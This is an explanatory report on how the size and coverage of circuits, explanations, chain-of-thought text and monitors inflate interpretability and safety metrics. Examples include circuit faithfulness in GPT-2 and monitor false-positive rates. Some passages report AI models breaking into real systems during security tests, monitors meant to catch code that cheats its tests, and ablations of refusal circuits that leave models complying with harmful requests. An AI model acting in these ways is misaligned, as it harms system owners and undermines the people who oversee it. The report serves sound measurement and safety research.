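# Size and coverage confounds in safety and interpretability metrics

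## What does it mean for size to confound a metric?

A size confound is a difference in score between two objects that comes from how much each one contains rather than from what the score is meant to measure, such as accuracy or insight. Library scientists noticed decades ago that a search that returns more documents will usually return more of the useful ones, whether or not it is a good search. In AI safety and in interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), researchers score proposed mechanisms, explanations, reasoning texts and alarm systems, all of which can vary in size. Larger ones often score higher, sometimes because they are better.

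### What researchers score

A language model can be drawn as a graph in which the nodes are its components and an edge connects two nodes when one uses the other's output. A circuit is a subset of this graph hypothesized to perform a particular task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. To test a circuit for this task, researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing the values on the other edges with zeros, averages, or the values from an altered prompt in which the war starts in 1901. Circuit faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains after this ablation.

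The two main forms of explanation are short descriptions of what a unit inside the network responds to, such as "pets", and a model's own accounts of why it gave an answer. Explanation faithfulness is whether such an account names the factors that influenced the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, test this by inserting a word into the question, then checking whether the model's answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word.

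Many current models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade these texts on legibility (whether a human can follow the reasoning) and on what they call coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output). Both are components of monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from the CoT what the model did.

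The reader is often another program, called a monitor, that looks at a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activations and flags suspected harm or error. The formal set-up in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) has four parts: the prompt, the chain of thought, the model's final answer or action, and the attribute the monitor is meant to detect, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests.

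Size is how much any of these objects contains: edges in a circuit, words in an explanation, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a CoT. Coverage is the share of the whole that the object includes or, for a monitor, the share of cases it flags. A smaller object can have greater coverage. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind a copying task in several open models. They kept 4.3% of 80,581 edges (about 3,500) in Pythia-410m and 9.4% of 10,009 (about 940) in Pythia-1b. The Pythia-1b circuit is much smaller but has more than twice the coverage.

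In this report, "coverage" without a qualifier counts everything, relevant or not. Other writers use the word more narrowly. Zhang and Zhang (2018), in an encyclopedia entry on search systems, describe recall as coverage of the relevant documents, while the coverage of a CoT, as Emmons and colleagues use the term, concerns steps of reasoning.

### The basic rates, in a model of 1,000 parts

Suppose a model has 1,000 parts, of which 20 matter for some task, and suppose somebody knows which 20. (In practice usually nobody does, which is a large part of the trouble.) An interpretability method selects 50 parts, and 12 of those turn out to be among the 20. A confusion table sorts the parts by what the method chose and by what is true:

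| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Not selected | 8 | 942 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of the relevant parts that the method selected, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of the selected parts that are relevant, here 12 of 50, or 24%. *The Relationship between Recall and Precision* (Buckland and Gey, 1994) describes recall as the completeness of a search and precision as its purity. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the irrelevant parts that the method selected, here 38 of 980, or 3.9%. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor, with cases in place of parts, so its FPR is the share of innocent cases that set off an alarm.

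Now take a second method, which picks 600 of the 1,000 parts at random. On average, it will pick 60% of the parts that matter, so its expected recall is also 60% and the two methods tie on recall. But the other rates show that the second method is picking at random. Its precision is 12 in 600, or 2%, which is the proportion of useful parts in the whole model, and its FPR is 60%, the same as its recall.

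So the chance level for recall rises with coverage. Buckland and Gey draw it as a straight diagonal line, because a random selection of any given share of a collection can be expected to contain the same share of the relevant items. Dividing recall by coverage makes the two methods comparable. The lottery scores 60/60, or 1, which is chance, and the selection of 50 scores 60/5, or 12, which is twelve times chance. Precision gives the same ratio, since 24% is twelve times 2%. A random 50 parts would contain one of the 20 on average, and would contain 12 or more less than once in a hundred billion draws.

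Dividing by coverage removes the advantage of large selections but introduces a bias towards small ones. A method that selects 60% of the parts can never score above 1.67 on this ratio, even if it finds all 20, whereas a method that selects 5% can score as high as 20.

Many methods give every part or case a number instead of making a yes-or-no selection, and somebody then chooses a cut-off. The usual summary for these methods is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, lowering the cut-off to flag more cases can't raise it. But it is a weak guard against over-inclusion when positives are rare. Suppose a selection contains all 20 of the parts that matter plus 20 useless ones. Half of the selection is wrong, yet its false positive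 rate (FPR) is only 2% and its AUROC (counting ties as half) is 0.99. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that this kind of rarity is the main reason several popular metrics fail to penalise bad descriptions of neurons.

### When a higher score is a confound, and when it is not

A larger object can outscore a smaller one for three quite different reasons.

Sometimes a metric's definition guarantees that size will confound it. The denominator of recall stays at 20 however many parts a method selects, so adding a part can raise recall but never lower it. Any metric that counts hits and ignores false alarms behaves this way. For a neuron that responds to pets, recall gives the description "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". Switching to precision alone reverses the bias, since a selection of one correct item scores 100%. Averaging can hide both problems.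 *Unranked Recall/Precision*, a teaching slide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a search system that returns one document for easy queries and 20,000 for hard ones. Its average recall and average precision are both 0.5, which looks respectable even though the slide calls this a "totally unreasonable approach".

Circuit faithfulness behaves much like recall here, but the guarantee is weaker. The full model is perfectly faithful to itself, but adding components to a smaller circuit can lower its faithfulness because some components make the right answer less likely. When Shi and colleagues removed edges one by one from a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, its faithfulness did not fall steadily, and they point to such components as an explanation.

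In other cases the metric's definition doesn't guarantee a dependence on size, but size happens to correlate with both the score and the label (the true answer for each case). Suppose we have 100 long and 100 short transcripts of a model at work, and 40 of the long ones and 10 of the short ones contain misbehaviour. A "detector" that gives every long transcript a high score and every short one a low score will catch 80% of the misbehaviour at an FPR of 40%, for an AUROC of 0.70. If long transcripts are compared only with long ones, and short with short, its AUROC drops to 0.5. The 0.70 supports the claim that length is useful for deciding which transcripts to read first, but not the claim that the detector can recognise misbehaviour.

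The standard defence against a confound is to compare groups that match on it. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether models handle rare and common words with different circuits. Rare words also tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so they used only lowercase words and matched the distribution of word lengths across frequency groups.

Sometimes including more does improve the thing being measured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using a crude first stage that passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. This wider scan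 found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

The fourth incident had been in the records since January, and only wider coverage exposed it, so coverage is not a confound here. Correcting for the size of the search by counting incidents per transcript would lower the rate from one in 47,000 to about one in 120 million, but this drop would not mean that the second search was worse. The rest of the 481 million transcripts, where the search found no incidents, are also informative to the extent that one trusts the two stages to notice an incident.

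Longer chains of thought (CoTs) raise the same possibility. A CoT that leaves out half the steps is shorter and less useful to anyone checking the model. But added length helps only if the extra words carry information. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* treats as central the mutual information between the CoT and the output given the prompt, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already revealed. Random filler adds tokens without changing that quantity.

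All of these can occur together in real data. A long CoT may give the monitor useful information, give a lenient grader more to approve of, and come from a harder problem on which the model was more likely to go wrong. Separating these requires a causal account of what the extra length does, which a correlation between length and score cannot provide.

### Two baselines

The easiest check is to score the object that includes everything. For a circuit this is the whole model, for a monitor it is a rule that flags every case, and for an explanation it is a list of every factor. Siegel and colleagues discuss an earlier measure, the Counterfactual Test, which marks an explanation as unfaithful if it omits an inserted word that changed the answer. A model that repeats the entire question verbatim gets a perfect score, although its "explanation" contains no information about which words mattered.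 If the include-everything baseline gets the top score, a high score on the metric is not evidence of quality by itself. A low score can still be evidence of poor quality. For example, a selection of 60% of the parts with 30% recall does worse than a random selection of the same size, which would average 60% recall.

The size-matched random baseline is a stricter test, which compares the object's score with the scores of many random objects of the same size. Shi and colleagues use this comparison in a statistical test for circuits. They generate 100 random circuits by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit has the required number of edges, then test whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of circuits built this way. They consider the same-size version an easy but important test. Building the random circuits from complete paths seems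 wise, since edges chosen at random would often be disconnected, and outperforming them would prove little.

Beating chance at a given size is a weak test, and even matching size exactly removes only one source of error. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of exactly equal size, made by editing known reference circuits, and finds that the circuit that behaves worse on new prompts can still get the higher faithfulness score.

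### Why this bears on safety claims

AI developers now publish arguments that the risk from their models is low, and parts of those arguments rest on measurements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as a series of numbered claims. One of these rests on the company's alignment assessment, and an appendix covers evaluations of its automated monitoring. Suppose such a report states that a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions. Without the false positive rate, a reader cannot tell whether the monitor distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones or flags nearly everything, producing more alarms than people can check.

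Outside reviewers often have only the report itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. If such a report omits how much a monitor flagged or how large a circuit was, these reviewers cannot reconstruct it. Over-correcting for size is also a problem. If a metric divides out the benefit of a wider search, a developer that searches harder looks no safer and has one less reason to do so.

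## Why do larger circuits look more faithful?

Circuit faithfulness usually rises as researchers leave more of the model running, whether or not the circuit is a good explanation. It can also be hard to determine how much of the model a circuit contains.

### Scoring a circuit

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (an attention head moves information from one position in the text to another). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and attributed it to 26 of the 144 heads. They tested the circuit like this:

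1. Choose the components to keep, here the 26 heads.
2. Ablate the other heads. Wang and colleagues replaced each one's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gives and who receives.
3. Run what remains on the original sentences and measure the logit difference, which is the raw score the model gives to "Mary" minus the raw score it gives to "John".
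4. Compare this with the logit difference of the full model.

The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a formula that also takes account of what the model can do with everything ablated:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

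Here m is the logit difference, and the "empty" circuit is the model with every component ablated. The subtraction matters when the empty circuit still gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. Suppose the full model scores 4, while the empty circuit and a proposed circuit both score 1. Dividing 1 by 4 would attribute 25% of the behaviour to the proposed circuit although it contributes nothing, whereas f is 0.

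When the circuit is the whole model, the numerator and denominator are equal, so f is exactly 1. As a circuit grows from empty to the whole model, one component at a time, f therefore goes from 0 to 1, but it need not rise at every step. Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0 and the model has three heads that add 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 3. Then f is 0.67 with the first head, 1.33 with the first two, and 1 with all three.

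GPT-2 small has heads like the third one. Wang and colleagues found two that push against the correct name, and speculate that they help the model avoid overconfident predictions. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an f of 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. When the researchers lowered their threshold to include more components, f approached 1 slowly, sometimes moving away from it. A score above 1 is no better than a score of 1. It means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, often because it omits components that push against that answer.

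### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues did not rely on faithfulness alone. Writing F for the average logit difference, M for the model and C for the circuit, they set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from both the circuit and the model should leave them performing similarly, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
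- **Minimality:** the circuit has no idle parts. For every component v there is some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference, so |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness requires a circuit to include the redundant components that the model can use for the task. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the explanation. If we remove that sub-circuit from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still produces the answer. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

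This favors larger circuits, and neither faithfulness nor completeness limits their size. If the circuit C is the whole model M, then F(C∖K) equals F(M∖K) for every K. Following earlier work, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the entire network is trivially optimal on both criteria. The whole model fails minimality, however, because some of its components do nothing for the task, whatever else is removed. The minimality test allows a set K to be removed first so that a redundant component doesn't look useless just because another component is still doing the same job.

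Minimality was easy to satisfy. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference. Shi and colleagues later set a stricter test for edges. They added a random path to a circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the performance changed. Removing an edge from the original circuit should change performance more than removing one of these presumably useless edges. The IOI circuit and the circuit for completing year ranges both failed. In two of the circuits they examined, they could remove 20% of the edges with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

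The backup heads did not make the IOI circuit more faithful. Wang and colleagues compared it with a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, at least ten heads in total. The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the larger circuit came within 0.46. The larger circuit did better on completeness when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. Both circuits did badly when the researchers searched for the most damaging subsets to remove, with gaps as large as 3.09 for the larger circuit.

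Extra components can improve an explanation without improving its faithfulness score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked at sentences where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. By their measurement, the 26-head circuit has an f of 0.956 but reproduces only 15% of the model's errors. An automatically discovered circuit of roughly 260 edges has an f of 1.486 and reproduces 11%, while one of 6,498 edges has an f of 0.987 and reproduces 42%. Different algorithms produced these circuits, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. A second experiment came closer to isolating it by adding 63 head-and-position pairs to the original circuit. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75% on fresh sentences and lowered agreement by 0.41 percentage points on sentences the model gets right. Matched random additions did less well, so the gain reflects which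 components the researchers added as well as how many.

### How much does a 26-head circuit keep?

Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. But they kept each head only at the positions in the sentence where they believed it contributed, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Keeping the same heads at every position would leave about sixteen times as many pairs active, and a paper could still call it a 26-head circuit.

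They also never ablated the MLPs, the model's other main components, which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters in its layers. Ablating every MLP after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, so the circuit's 87% depends on a large part of the model that its head count leaves out. Leaving the MLPs intact may be reasonable in a study of attention, but it makes the circuit hard to compare with one whose reported size includes MLPs.

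Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by rescoring published circuits. Their main variations on the IOI circuit were these:

- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating by node keeps every connection among the chosen heads, while ablating by edge keeps only the connections on the circuit's list. The node version ought to leave more of the model running, yet the circuit scored substantially higher when they ablated edges. With the original token positions, its median score was well over 100%. Some of the extra connections may work against the right answer.
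- **The replacement value.** Replacing activations with those from one altered sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over many. Even the number of sentences in the average mattered: the more they included, the higher the score.
- **Token positions.** Ignoring the specified positions lowered the score. On another published circuit, for completing the documentation of Python functions, it was enforcing the positions that produced low scores, which suggests that this circuit does significant work elsewhere in the text.

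These differences can be large. Zhang and colleagues scored the same 26 heads at 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with values from altered sentences.

The replacement value affects a circuit's size as well as its score, because it determines what an "ablated" component still contributes. Replacing an activation with its average over sentences with random names removes the identity of the names but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Setting the activation to zero removes that too. Miller and colleagues show the effect on size in a tiny transformer whose workings were known because it was compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs that edge under zero ablation but not when activations are replaced with those from another input, so the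 correct circuit is a different size under each method.

The bottom of the scale, which is the fully ablated model's score, can also change with the ablation method. In a task about which of three sports a famous athlete plays, ablating the whole model with average values left it at about 33% accuracy, which is chance. Ablating it with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport left it at 0%, because those values carried a wrong answer. A circuit with a raw accuracy of 33% would therefore show a real contribution only under the second method.

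Sometimes an ablation doesn't remove the component it is meant to remove. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that was supposed to zero one head in GPT-2 small. The code acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs, so it zeroed a slice of the mixture instead. None of the five heads it ranked as most important were among the top five found by a corrected version.

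### Restoring several layers at once

The same problem affects experiments on a single part of the model, because researchers must choose how big a part to intervene on. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times: on the normal prompt, then with random noise added to the words that name the subject, then with the same noise but selected internal values restored from the first run. If restoring a value brings back "Seattle", the value matters. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

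Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention layer had "generally negligible effects", so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at a time and plotted each result at the centre of its window. For the MLPs, the average probability recovered to 15.0% at the best location, in a window centred on layer 17. That result comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, though a reader could mistake the plot for evidence that layer 17 alone recalls the fact.

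Restoring ten layers will naturally have a larger effect than restoring one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten, so dividing by the number of layers would not have removed the window's advantage.

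They suggest two explanations. Restoring neighbouring layers may stop corrupted information from flowing between them, which would inflate the peak. Or the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can do alone, in which case the joint effect is real and the single-layer results understate it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it seems sensible to follow their advice of trying single layers first, using a window only if the individual effects are small, and attributing the result to the window as a whole. Meng and colleagues did find that the individual effects were small. A later study, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), also found that single layers had little effect. It used windows of two layers by two positions and avoided larger ones because they might inflate the plots.

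### Ablations of equal size

Size also confounds ablation experiments, because removing more of a model does more damage. This matters for claims that particular heads or neurons are responsible for safety. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that when researchers ablate more "safety heads", the model answers more harmful requests. We would expect this if those heads produce refusals, but we might also see it if refusal is fragile and breaks when a model loses enough heads of any kind. Distinguishing these explanations requires ablating the same number of other components.

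In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this control on three open models that had not yet had safety training. They looked for a "refusal circuit" containing less than 1% of the MLP units and measured how often the model refused harmful requests before and after ablating it. They then ablated the same number of randomly chosen units.

| Refusal rate | Intact model | Circuit ablated | Random units ablated |
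|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 0.6% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 0.6% | 42% |

Ablating the circuit has a larger effect than ablating random units in every case, so the claim holds. But random ablation alone produced nearly two thirds of the drop on Qwen and about a third on Llama. Without the last column, a reader would credit the whole drop to the circuit. The rate at which the models complied with harmful requests is stronger evidence for the circuit, because a damaged model can stop refusing without becoming helpful to an attacker. That rate rose to around 90% in all three models when the researchers ablated the circuit, but rose much less when they ablated random units.

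This control has two weaknesses. It uses only one random draw for each model, and it matches the number of units but not how they were chosen. Yu and colleagues optimised their circuit so that the rest of the model would comply with harmful requests, while the random units were not optimised at all. A stricter comparison would optimise a set of the same size for some unrelated behaviour and measure how much refusal drops when that set is removed.

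Their training experiments show a similar pattern. Training only the refusal circuit to be safer cut the success rate of harmful requests on Llama from 50% to about 5%. Training a random selection of the same size cut it to about 20%, which is about two-thirds of the improvement.

The contrast between selected and random neurons can be much sharper when the sets are smaller. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that ablating 50 selected neurons in Qwen3-4B reduced a measure of the model's tendency to refuse by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. One likely reason is that ablating only 50 neurons does little general damage, whereas ablating 1% of a model with billions of parameters removes thousands of units.

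Sometimes ablating the selected heads works little better than ablating random ones. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies heads that cause image models to be misled by text written in a picture. In one set of experiments, on models that answer questions about images, ablating random heads from the same layers worked essentially as well as ablating the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. Ablating the selected heads did better only on the hardest questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. The researchers therefore do not claim that their selection is superior for those models.

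A fair random baseline has to match more than the number of components. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that removing any five heads from the first layer of some models is destructive, while removing five random heads spread over later layers does almost nothing. If the selected heads are in the first layer, comparing them with random heads from the whole model makes the selection look special, but random heads from the same layer do so much harm that the comparison can't reveal much. The same problem applies to neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports smaller effects after excluding neurons that are large only because of their position, since "ablation rewards size". It also found that a few random sets include neurons the model can't do without, so a single random draw can be misleading. By the end of the model's training, the selected neurons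 for 8 of 16 concepts did more damage than any of 320 random sets of equal size.

Even when a circuit does better than random sets matched for size and layer, its heads may be important to the model in general rather than specific to the task. Huang selected five heads in GPT-2 small for their effect on a copying task, then compared them on new examples with 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 sets matched by layer. None of the 2,000 sets damaged copying as much. But the five heads also hurt the model's performance on arithmetic, and the extra harm to copying relative to arithmetic was not clearly greater than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun), so their importance may not be specific to copying.

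## How can circuits of different sizes be compared fairly?

Suppose one circuit keeps 500 edges and has a faithfulness of 0.8, while another keeps 2,000 edges and has a faithfulness of 0.9. To judge between them, researchers have tried averaging the score over many sizes, comparing each circuit with random circuits of the same size, and counting the edges each circuit needs to reach a target score. These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

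### Averaging over many sizes

Most automatic methods don't produce a single circuit. They give every edge an importance score, and the researcher then keeps the top 1%, the top 10% or any other share. For their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues score each method at ten sizes, keeping 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. They plot the faithfulness f against the share of edges k and summarise the curve with two numbers:

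- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, ∫ f(k) dk. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk. Zero is best.

The curve has only ten points, so they estimate these areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting strips.

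CPR and CMD can disagree because f can exceed 1. For example, a method's circuits might have an f of 0 below 1% of edges, 1.5 from 1% to 50%, and 1 for the full model. Its CPR would be 1.36, higher than the 1.0 of a method whose circuits match the model perfectly at every size, but its CMD would be 0.38, where the ideal is 0. CPR measures how well a method finds the components that help with a task, and CMD measures how closely the circuits behave like the model. MIB's code ranks the edges differently for the two scores. CMD seems more relevant if the aim is to explain the model.

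The choice between CMD and CPR matters in practice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on MIB, reports that one submission had especially strong CMD scores, another had the highest CPR scores, and there was no clear winner. The submission with strong CMD scores had removed components whose effects were inconsistent across inputs, which may have made its circuits behave more like the whole model. The competition kept both scores, apparently on the same linear scale.

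That scale weakens the correction for size. Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, about 90% of the area lies above 10% of edges, and 10% of the edges in GPT-2 small is already more than 3,000. The trapezoidal rule gives the ten measurements these weights in CPR:

| Share of edges kept | 1% or less (four sizes) | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.4% | 2% | 4% | 7.5% | 20% | 40% | 25% |

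The measurement at 100% is always 1, so a quarter of the weight goes to a point where every method gets the same result. The measurement at 50% has almost thirty times the weight of the four smallest sizes combined.

Suppose one method reaches f = 0.9 at 1% of edges and another reaches it only at 10%. Both score 0 at smaller sizes, stay at 0.9 up to 50%, and reach 1 with the full model. For the 1% method, the area is 0.002 between 0.5% and 1%, 0.441 between 1% and 50%, and 0.475 between 50% and 100%, which totals 0.918. The 10% method's area is 0.858, so reaching 0.9 with a circuit ten times smaller adds 0.06. The 1% method would lose that lead if its f at 50% of edges dropped from 0.9 to 0.75.

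A logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold reduction in size takes up the same width, would separate these methods much more clearly:

| Smallest size at which f = 0.9 | CPR (linear scale) | Average f (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of edges | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 1% of edges | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 10% of edges | 0.86 | 0.35 |

On the linear scale, shrinking a circuit from 1% to 0.1% of edges changes the score by less than 0.01, even though it might turn a circuit that nobody will ever read into one that someone could read in an afternoon. The weakness of the logarithmic scale is that it gives a lot of weight to tiny circuits that don't work at all.

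Mueller and colleagues also point out that the upper and lower limits of faithfulness are unclear, so they include a model that they trained to contain a known circuit. They can compare a method's edges with the correct ones and calculate an AUROC without relying on faithfulness. This only works for models built to contain a known circuit.

### Comparing with random circuits

The alternative to averaging over sizes is a size-matched random baseline. Shi and colleagues include one in a larger set of statistical tests, three of which are deliberately strict. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples, within ten percentage points. In the independence test, removing the circuit should leave a remainder whose performance is unrelated to the model's. The minimality test looks for edges that matter no more than randomly added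 ones. They applied all three to two circuits that were known in advance, because the models had been compiled from short programs, and to four that researchers had found by hand in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation (docstring) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
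| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no evidence of a problem, so using too little data makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

The more flexible tests compare the proposed circuit with random circuits. The proposed circuit has to win at least 96 of 100 comparisons for researchers to conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that it beats 90% of random circuits. Researchers can make the test harder by letting the random circuits be larger than the proposed one. The IOI and year-range circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% as large as the model.

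A random circuit containing 90% of a model's edges is still missing a tenth of them, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. If every edge of the proposed circuit is necessary, a random circuit can match it only by containing all of them. If edges were drawn independently, a random 90% of the model would contain all of a 10-edge circuit 35% of the time, but all of a 50-edge circuit only 0.5% of the time. (Shi and colleagues add whole paths, so their numbers will differ.) A larger proposed circuit is therefore harder to match by luck, and the comparison still partly favors size. Shi and colleagues partly address this by plotting how often the random circuits contain the proposed one. The induction and docstring circuits look similar in the plain comparison, but the induction circuit is closer to the ideal on this second plot.

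They also ran the test in reverse by removing circuits from the model. Removing any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the proposed circuit, removing the docstring circuit was no longer unusually damaging. For the IOI and year-range tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the proposed circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

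Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, used the same framework to check circuits found by their method, CD-T. CD-T splits each activation into the part that comes from a chosen component and the rest, then follows both through the network. Their circuits contain 0.4% of the available units for the IOI task, 5.5% for year ranges and 31.3% for docstrings. They report that these circuits beat at least 80% of random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size on the first two tasks, and up to 80% of its size on docstrings.

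Their abstract describes the circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but 80% is how often the circuits were more faithful, not how much more faithful they were. They also repeated the sampling only ten times. If that means ten random circuits at each size, even beating all ten would be weak evidence for the 80% figure, since a circuit that beats exactly 80% of random circuits would beat all ten 11% of the time.

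### Why beating random edges is a weak test

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits for their copying task (five models, five sets of words and three repetitions) with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets. However, they drew the random edges uniformly from the whole graph, without requiring them to connect to one another.

An edge is useful only if it lies on an unbroken path from the input to the output. The standard mechanism for copying uses one attention head that looks at the previous token and a second that uses the first head's output to find what to copy. A path from the input through both heads to the output needs three edges. The circuits in Pythia-1.4b keep about 2.8% of edges, so a random set of that size has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of including all three edges of a particular path. In Pythia-70m, whose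 circuits keep 31% of edges, the chance is about 3%. A model has many possible paths, but a circuit can still outperform a random set of the same size much more easily when it keeps a small share of the edges.

Even when a sensible method chooses a circuit's edges, the circuit can perform badly because those edges are disconnected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect of each removal. They also tried EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring edges. At matched sizes in the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. They attribute EAP-IG's poor results to disconnected edges. If edges ranked by importance can perform this badly, randomly chosen edges are a weak baseline.

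Many different circuits can also pass the same test. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search in Pythia-1.4b with fresh examples from the same group of words. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 38.5% of the edges found in at least one of them. Every circuit beat its random sets, so passing cannot show that a circuit is *the* mechanism for the task.

A comparison with random edges also cannot show that a circuit's edges are specific to anything. Bayat Makou and colleagues found some edges only in the circuits for one frequency group, such as rare words. When they added these edges to the core that all the groups shared, accuracy rose by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding equally many random edges contributed only 1–3%, which shows that the group's own edges are useful. But those edges helped with the other groups 81–97% as much as with their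 own, so they are largely generic.

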